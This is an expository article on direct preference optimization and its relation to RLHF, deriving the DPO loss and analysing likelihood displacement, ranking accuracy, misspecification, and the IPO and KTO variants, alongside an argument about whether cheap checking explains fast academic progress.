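# Direct preference optimization and low-budget academic progress in post-training

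## What preference training is, and the claim about money and checking

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for teaching a language model which kinds of answer people prefer. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better and one as worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented the method in May 2023; all six authors were at Stanford University. DPO uses a single loss function to do the job of a longer and more expensive procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Within a year, other groups, many of them at universities, had published a series of variations on it. Some observers take this as evidence that research fields in general move fast when their results are cheap to check, regardless of funding. Whether the episode supports that claim depends a good deal on what these methods do and what they replaced.

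### From predicting text to comparing answers

In pretraining, developers feed a language model an enormous quantity of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. This makes the model good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering people. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, because web pages often look like that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, starts from the mismatch between predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and much of it is meant to close that gap.

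The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This helps a lot, but someone has to write every answer, and the training data contains no worse answers for comparison.

Comparing answers is often easier than writing or grading them. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. The basic unit of data in this field therefore became the preference pair, a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer.

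People often disagree even about judgments that are easier to make. When Ziegler and his co-authors at OpenAI each picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with the labelers they had hired through Scale AI on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the summaries. Any method that trains on human preferences, including DPO, learns from data about this noisy.

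### The three stages of RLHF

The model that made RLHF famous was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors. They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Next they had the contractors rank alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how much a labeler would like it. Finally they used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with no new human labels, to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. (Such a percentage is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's.)

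The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, since labelers supply only choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It says that the probability of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.5 and answer B has a reward of 0.5. Since σ(1.5 − 0.5) is about 0.73, the model predicts that labelers will choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would give about 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

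Training fits the reward model's predictions to the labelers' choices. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, so choices to which the reward model gave a low probability change it more. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

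The Bradley–Terry model relies on the fairly strong assumption that people's preferences place every answer to a prompt on a single scale. Such a scale can't represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it makes two groups of labelers with opposite tastes look like one undecided group.

The last stage has a trap in it. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and a language model under pressure to score well will wander off to places where the scores mean little. Ziegler and colleagues, following earlier work by Jaques and others, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting:

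$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy π is the model in training, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, and β is 0.1, that answer loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. The log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is why people call this the KL penalty. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less it changes to increase the reward.

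Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps some variety in the outputs and holds the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style experiments, they asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy move further from the original model, its reward rose but its samples read less naturally.

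The remaining step is to maximize *R*. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this directly, because an answer is a sequence of discrete token choices and gradients cannot pass back through those choices from the score to the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens in better-than-expected answers more probable and those in worse ones less so. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far any one batch of samples can move the model. It compares each token's new probability with the old one and removes the incentive to go further once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO for two million sampled answers per model.

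They also tried two ways of collecting the comparisons. In the offline version, all of the data came from the original model before reinforcement learning began. In the online version, they kept sending labelers new answers from the policy as it changed (on-policy data) and retrained the reward model on them. The choice made no real difference for the style tasks, but for summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with online data 71% of the time. DPO in its original form uses offline data, so it might give up some of this benefit.

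### Why outsiders struggled to copy it

By early 2023 the InstructGPT method was public, but hardly anyone outside the large companies could build something like it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject that many groups were struggling to get open replications of RLHF running when DPO appeared, and that most models people called "aligned" had only been through SFT. Alpaca, a well-known model from March 2023, was trained on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. One exception was StableVicuna, which came out that spring and which Lambert counts as the first open RLHF model. Its developers trained it with PPO on public datasets.

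Part of the difficulty was hardware. PPO training keeps three or four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and usually a value model that estimates an answer's expected score. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes before training overhead. The policy must also generate new answers throughout the run, one token at a time, which is slow.

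In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce a summarization result that OpenAI had published in 2020. Their work was the first open one to reproduce how quality improved with model size. They documented more than 20 details that the pipeline depends on, some of them very small. For example, many programmers use the same special token to end a text and to pad short texts to equal length. Training then masks out the ending along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop. Dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, makes the token probabilities irreproducible if left on, which spoils both the KL penalty and PPO's ratios. Even on machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors, they had to move the reference and reward models to ordinary memory for their 6.9-billion-parameter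 model.

The difficulty of checking outputs also limited what they could study. They picked summaries because summaries are short and their faults are fairly easy to spot, whereas judging 800 lines of generated code is hard.

Human data was also scarce. The OpenAssistant project recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who produced 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings, and released the collection in April 2023. A year later, in *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) still called it the only human dataset of that size to have been released. He thought DPO had made it much easier to get into alignment research, but that academics still lacked the resources, especially human data, to do RLHF as industry does it. DPO removed the need for a separate reward model and for sampling during training, but it still required preference pairs.

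### The argument in five premises

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, is a well-known advocate of the general form of the claim about money and checking. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) attributes the pace of machine learning to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun at once, and competing on public challenges with an agreed metric and a leaderboard. He argues that fields with only two of the three move noticeably more slowly. He dismisses the idea, which he says public relations encourages, that big technology companies have a monopoly on AI research.

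In a long footnote in the same paper, however, Donoho grants that industry put thousands of highly paid hires and billions of dollars of computing into deep learning, and argues that the same investment in other techniques would have improved them similarly. That may be right, but it means only that another technique could have taken deep learning's place, and the progress would still have depended on the investment. His thesis is also far from settled among his peers. The journal printed the article with 16 discussions, which are listed in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), and the title of one is a question about whether the idea can scale beyond machine learning.

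DPO looks like a cleaner case, because here the money seems to have been small. Applied to it, the argument needs five premises.

1. The work was cheap. University groups could afford the run cost, meaning the compute and labour that it takes to train one experimental model.
2. Its results were cheap to check. Researchers could find out quickly, for little money and with reasonable accuracy, whether a change had improved a model. Usually they asked a judge model, a strong language model such as GPT-4, to choose between two answers.
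3. Researchers produced new methods quickly.
4. The progress was real. The new methods gave better models under fair comparison, and the gains carried over to larger models and practical use.
5. Cheap checking, more than industrial money, explains the speed.

If all five premises hold, a funder who wants progress on a neglected problem would do better to pay for a good test of success than for a large computing cluster, and small groups could be expected to do the rest of the work. The argument is less encouraging for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because much of that work has no good test. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, repeated trials correct undetected errors in most fields, but alignment lacks the safe feedback loops for this. By the five-premise argument, extra money would do little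 for such work until somebody found a way to check it.

Each premise can fail on its own, and the effect on the argument depends on which one does. Training runs may have been cheap only because they used base models, datasets, judge models and software that somebody else had paid to create. In that case, only the last step of an expensive process was cheap, and industrial money is still part of the explanation.

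A cheap check can also be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues warned of this when they used Scale AI's labelers both to train their models and to grade them, a practice they called "perilous". A good grade showed only that the model had fitted those labelers' judgments, not that the judgments captured what anyone cared about. Using a judge model with fixed preferences risks the same problem on a larger scale. A field that relied on one could publish a new method every month, each with a higher win rate than the last, and make no progress. A fast stream of new methods is therefore not, by itself, evidence of improvement.

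The causal claim is the most open to doubt of the five, because it can be false even when the other four are true. Low run cost and low checking cost are separate conditions that were both present here, and either might explain the pace. Other possible explanations are the timing of a few free releases, or one good piece of mathematics that left many easy variations to try. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he lists difficulty in evaluating the work separately from shortage of compute, staff and time as obstacles to handing alignment research over to AI systems. Separating the effects of the two costs requires cases where only one of them is low. Pretraining research is an obvious candidate, since training a model can cost a fortune while measuring how well it predicts held-out text costs very little.

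## How direct preference optimization works

The derivation of the DPO loss fits on a page and starts from two formulas that RLHF already uses, the KL-penalized reward and the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues argued that minimizing this loss optimizes the same objective as RLHF. Their argument is correct under certain assumptions, only some of which real language models satisfy.

### Deriving the loss

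The last stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average penalized reward *R*, which is the reward *r* minus β times log(π/π_ref):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, here over prompts *x* from a dataset and answers *y* that the policy itself generates.

Suppose that the policy could be any probability distribution over answers. The problem then has an exact solution:

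$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, divide the objective by −β, so that the task becomes to minimize the average of log(π/π_ref) − *r*/β. With the definitions of π* and *Z*, this quantity is the same as

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}-\log Z(x)$$

The average of the first term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The second term doesn't depend on π. The best policy is therefore π*.

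The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by the sum of these products, *Z*, called the partition function, so that the new probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If β = 1, the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, their sum is 2.79, and the new probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

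In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues credited the formula to earlier work going back to 2007. The formula is hard to use with a language model because computing *Z* means summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ answers of exactly 100 tokens.

Their own move was to run the formula backwards. Given a policy, one can ask which reward would make that policy the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

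$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

The intractable *Z* is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When the expression above replaces the rewards in that model, the two *Z* terms cancel. Writing *y_w* for the chosen answer and *y_l* for the rejected one:

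$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

What remains is to put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π* and to fit it to the labelers' choices, exactly as one would fit a reward model. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

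### What the cancellation removes

*r̂* is the implicit reward. The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score, which explains the subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. After fitting a reward model, RLHF still has to find the policy that maximizes it. DPO doesn't need this second step, because the policy that defines the implicit reward is, by construction, already optimal for it.

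RLHF needs fresh samples and reinforcement learning because it averages over text that the policy generates. DPO removes the sampling loop by averaging over a fixed dataset. It only needs the policy's probabilities for existing answers, which a language model can compute for every token of an answer in one pass, with gradients, as in SFT. The reference model never changes, so its probabilities can be computed in a single pass over the data before training starts. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code.

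*Z* cancels only because the data consists of comparisons between answers. If labelers gave each answer an absolute score instead, there would be no second reward to subtract, and *Z* would stay in the equation.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that a reward of this form can express as much as a separate reward model. Two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref). The proof assumes that π can be any distribution, which will be important later.

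### The gradient and the role of beta

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

where *r̂* is the implicit reward. Training steps go against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. The σ term sets how hard. If the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, the weight is close to 1. It is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 0 once the order is right by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

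The parameter β first appeared as the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. In the loss, it sets how far the policy must move to produce a given implicit reward. To give the chosen answer an implicit reward 0.8 higher than the rejected one, the policy must shift the log of the ratio between their probabilities by 8 from its value under the reference model if β is 0.1, but only by 1.6 if β is 0.5. With a larger β, the policy therefore reaches the same loss after a smaller shift, and the weight on that pair of answers shrinks sooner. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in their sentiment experiments.

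PPO applies the KL penalty to the text the policy generates during training. The DPO loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset, and no term in it measures how the probability of any other text changes.

### A worked example

This example uses a β of 0.1 and one prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a value of −60 is ordinary and would result from sixty tokens with an average probability of about 37%. The reference model gives the chosen answer −60 and the rejected answer −55, making the rejected answer about 150 times as likely under that model. The table shows a policy at three hypothetical points in training.

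| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Early | −59 | −57 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| Middle | −58 | −61 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| Late | −64 | −71 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.231 |

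At the middle point, the chosen answer has gained 2 over the reference model and the rejected answer has lost 6. Multiplying by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.6 and a margin of 0.8. The loss is −log σ(0.8), or about 0.371, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.8), or about 0.310. Most people would expect the method to behave this way, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

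### Likelihood displacement

At the late point the loss is lower still because the rejected answer has fallen further than the chosen one, even though the chosen answer is now about 400 times less likely than at the middle point and about 55 times less likely than before training. Several groups noticed this pattern in real training runs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), defining it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the preference loss also falls. Since probabilities add up to one, other text must gain the probability that the two answers lose. The displacement is benign if that text is about as good as the chosen answer, for instance a paraphrase of it. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the text is much worse.

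Direct preference optimization can lower the probability of the chosen answer, even though its gradient includes a term that raises it. The model uses the same parameters to compute the probabilities of both answers, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of similar text. In many preference pairs, the most similar text is the chosen answer.

Researchers had earlier attributed the effect to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues reproduced it in a much simpler setting. They ran DPO on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters using a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and took a one-token answer. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the tokens that gained probability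 were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". Training the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

Razin and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A language model turns the prompt into a vector and scores each possible next token by how well the token's vector lines up with it. DPO favours tokens whose vectors line up with the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" are close in meaning, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, and what is left can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. For longer answers, the researchers derived a similarity score, called the CHES score, from the model's internal vectors. They tested it by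 training on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores, and the chosen answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores. Earlier work had proposed counting the edits that separate the two texts, but this count did not usefully predict the loss.

In one experiment, using DPO to make models refuse unsafe requests more often had the opposite effect. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers per request, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained with DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Both models already refused most of the requests before training, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training on those pairs lowered the probability of refusals in general.

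The setup was unfavourable for DPO because the task was very narrow and the dataset was full of near-duplicates. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there, and Lambert writes that its exact practical impact is not well known. Displacement is also fairly easy to prevent once someone looks for it, though the loss alone would not have revealed it here. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers stopped the fall in refusals. Adding an SFT term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability also stopped it, though filtering gave higher refusal rates.

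### Why trained models still rank pairs wrongly

At the early point in the table, the implicit reward is already higher for the chosen answer (0.1) than for the rejected one (−0.2), and the loss has fallen by a fifth. Yet the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability, −57 against −59. This is possible because the loss measures improvement over the reference model, which gave the rejected answer a much higher probability to begin with.

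Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish reward accuracy from ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more relevant because users receive text sampled from the policy. Well-known open models trained with RLHF or DPO, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, mostly had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, four such models scored between 40% and 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. Length explains part of this, because each extra token lowers an answer's probability and labelers tend to choose the longer answer. When probabilities were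 adjusted for length, the same four models scored 53% or 54%.

Some wrong rankings are what the objective asks for. Chen and colleagues show that a perfectly trained policy, whether the method is RLHF or DPO, satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where α is the share of people who prefer the chosen answer. In the worked example, if α is 0.7, the ideal policy makes the chosen answer about 32 times as likely as the rejected one. If α is 0.6, it leaves the rejected answer 2.6 times as likely, because so slight a preference doesn't justify moving so far from the reference model. The break-even point is about 62%.

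Close calls explain only a small part of the observed failures, though. By this formula, ideal versions of the four models would have ranked more than 90% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly at typical values of β, without the length adjustment. That figure may be somewhat too high, since it is calculated as if the recorded votes were the true split of opinion, but it is still far above 40%.

Most of the gap arises because training stops long before the ideal. A pair flips to the correct order only when its loss falls below −log σ(β*c*), where *c* is the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected answer. In the worked example, *c* is 5 and the threshold is 0.474, which lies between the early and middle points. If *c* were 50, the threshold would be about 0.007. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's public preference data and followed 1,000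 of its training pairs. When held-out loss was lowest, which is when training usually stops, fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly had flipped. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs already in the right order.

Chen and colleagues rightly do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, since a model could rank existing answers perfectly and still write badly. Early in training, their model's ranking accuracy and its win rate under a GPT-4 judge rose together. Later, ranking accuracy and the loss on test data kept improving, but the win rate fell. DPO takes little compute partly because it never generates text during training, but the metrics computed along the way don't measure whether the model's writing has improved, so checking that requires generating answers and having them judged.

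### When the equivalence with RLHF holds

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, and that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. To reach the same optimum as standard RLHF in practice, DPO also needs enough data, covering enough of the possible answers, and training that finds the minimum of its loss. If preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, standard RLHF is affected too, because it fits its reward model with the same formula. Theoretical work in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on the assumptions about the reference model and the policy.

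In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that the two methods have the same objective only if, for every pair, the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected answer is smaller than the true difference in reward divided by β. In the worked example, this requires a reward difference above 0.5, which is the same 62% break-even point as before. They correctly note that when this condition isn't met, the DPO loss can decrease while the policy still prefers the rejected answer. But by their own formula, the optimal RLHF policy also prefers the rejected answer in these cases, which they acknowledge and call RLHF's optimal trade-off between reward and drift. The algebra behind DPO holds whichever answer the optimal policy prefers, so their condition seems to determine whether both methods rank a pair correctly, not whether the methods are equivalent.

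Their more useful point is that the gradient weight shrinks as the policy nears the correct order, especially for the pairs that the reference model had most wrong. When the order flips, the weight is 0.38 in the worked example, but it would be below 0.01 if the reference model had favoured the rejected answer by 50 instead of 5. Gaps of that size are plausible for long answers, and Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

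The requirement that the policy can represent any distribution is a more serious problem. A language model has far more possible answers than parameters, so it can't set each answer's probability independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can express, and that what counts as closest depends on which pairs are common in the data.

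Their example has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. At the start, θ is 0 and each answer has a probability of one third. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A to C, so DPO increases θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best answer. With β at 10, θ ends up at about 0.1, the probabilities become 37%, 30% and 33%, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have decreased θ, and so would DPO if most comparisons had been between A and B. DPO fails in this way even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

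Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes a β so large that the policy hardly moves, far above the 0.1 in the worked example. Their three-answer case doesn't depend on that assumption. At β = 0.1, the same data would push θ to about 10 and put nearly all the probability on A, which is still the second-best answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a rate for this kind of shortfall. With a misspecification of size γ, DPO falls short of the best policy by at least the order of γ, while RLHF falls short by at most the order of γ² if its reward model is large enough. If the reward model is too small, the two methods degrade comparably.

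It is harder to establish how much this harms a real language model. Gopalan and colleagues propose a corrected method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each answer in the dataset to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The difference is large, but they were testing their own method, and the extra adjustable numbers could help for reasons other than the one in the theory.

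## How IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change the method

The DPO loss has few parts, and researchers soon began to replace them. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are well-known methods that resulted. Like DPO, they are direct alignment methods, which need no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. They differ because their developers saw different problems with existing practice.

A single preference pair brings out most of the differences. Take the middle row of the earlier worked example, where the policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −58 and the rejected answer −61, while the reference model gives them −60 and −55. Suppose also that the chosen answer is 40 tokens long and the rejected answer 50. Compared with the reference model, the policy has moved the gap between them by 8 in favour of the chosen answer. Call this movement *h*:

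$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is −log σ(β*h*), which is 0.371 here if β is 0.1. Under DPO, the pair is correctly ordered, but another training step would still increase *h*.

### A fixed margin against overfitting

The DPO loss never reaches zero, so making *h* larger always lowers it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that this makes DPO prone to overfitting. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if everyone prefers one answer to the other, the difference in reward between them is infinite. The best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, and the KL penalty no longer holds the policy near the reference model.

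Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples can make preferences look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one answer and three people vote, all three will choose it about half the time. With a single vote per pair, every preference looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that this affects ordinary RLHF less because its reward model underfits the data, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

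Their remedy starts from a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *y* is an answer from the policy, *y′* is an answer from whatever model produced the dataset, and *p\** is the share of people who prefer *y* to *y′*. Ψ is any function that never decreases, and τ corresponds to β in DPO. If Ψ(*q*) is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. That function grows without limit as *q* approaches 1, and a rise from 99% to 99.6% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 73%, which is an odd objective for a chatbot.

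IPO, short for identity preference optimization, sets Ψ(*q*) = *q*, so that a gain of one percentage point counts the same everywhere. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The derivation uses every pair twice, with a target for *h* of 1/τ when the answers are in the recorded order and 0 when they are swapped. The average of the two squared errors is smallest when *h* is halfway between these targets, at 1/(2τ). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the same loss with β in place of τ and rescales it so that the target for the difference in implicit reward is one half for any β.

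With τ at 0.1, the target for *h* is 5. The example pair has an *h* of 8, which is too high, so its IPO loss is the squared error, 9, and the next training step would pull the two answers closer together. In the four rows of the earlier table, *h* is 0, 3, 8 and 12. The DPO loss falls with each row, while the IPO loss falls from 25 to 4 and then rises to 9 and 49.

DPO and IPO also treat disagreement among labelers differently. If labelers split 70 to 30 on this pair, the ideal *h* is about 8.5 for DPO and 2 for IPO. If they are unanimous, it is infinite for DPO and 5 for IPO. Because the reference model favoured the rejected answer by 5, an IPO policy that exactly meets the target of 5 only makes the two answers equally likely, even though every labeler preferred the same one. A smaller τ would raise the target, but it would do so for every pair in the dataset.

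Azar and colleagues did not train a language model. Their experiments had three or four possible answers and a policy with one parameter for each. In one experiment, the dataset contained three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO put all of the probability on A at every value of τ they tried, whereas IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when τ was large. For two answers with a unanimous preference, their formula gives the better answer a probability of 62% when τ is 1 and 99% when τ is 0.1, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended.

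This establishes where the minimum of the DPO loss lies, but it applies less directly to language models because training usually stops well short of that minimum, as Chen and colleagues found when they looked at ranking accuracy. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an existing defence and leave experiments on language models to future work.

### Single labels and prospect theory

A preference pair needs two answers to the same prompt and somebody to compare them. Single judgments that an answer is good or bad are easier to collect, and in *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked whether these would be enough. In an encouraging early experiment, they took a simplified, offline form of PPO and gave it a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one, with no reward model. It did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama 30B, though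 it was sensitive to its settings and sometimes unstable.

For a better loss they turned to prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. Their sensitivity fades as outcomes get further from that point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size, by a factor of 2.25 for the median participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) gives each answer a value with a similar S-shaped curve:

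$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here *r* is log(π_θ/π_ref) for the answer, which is DPO's implicit reward before multiplication by β. The reference point *z*₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and λ_y is whichever of the two applies to the answer. The parameter β controls how quickly the curve flattens.

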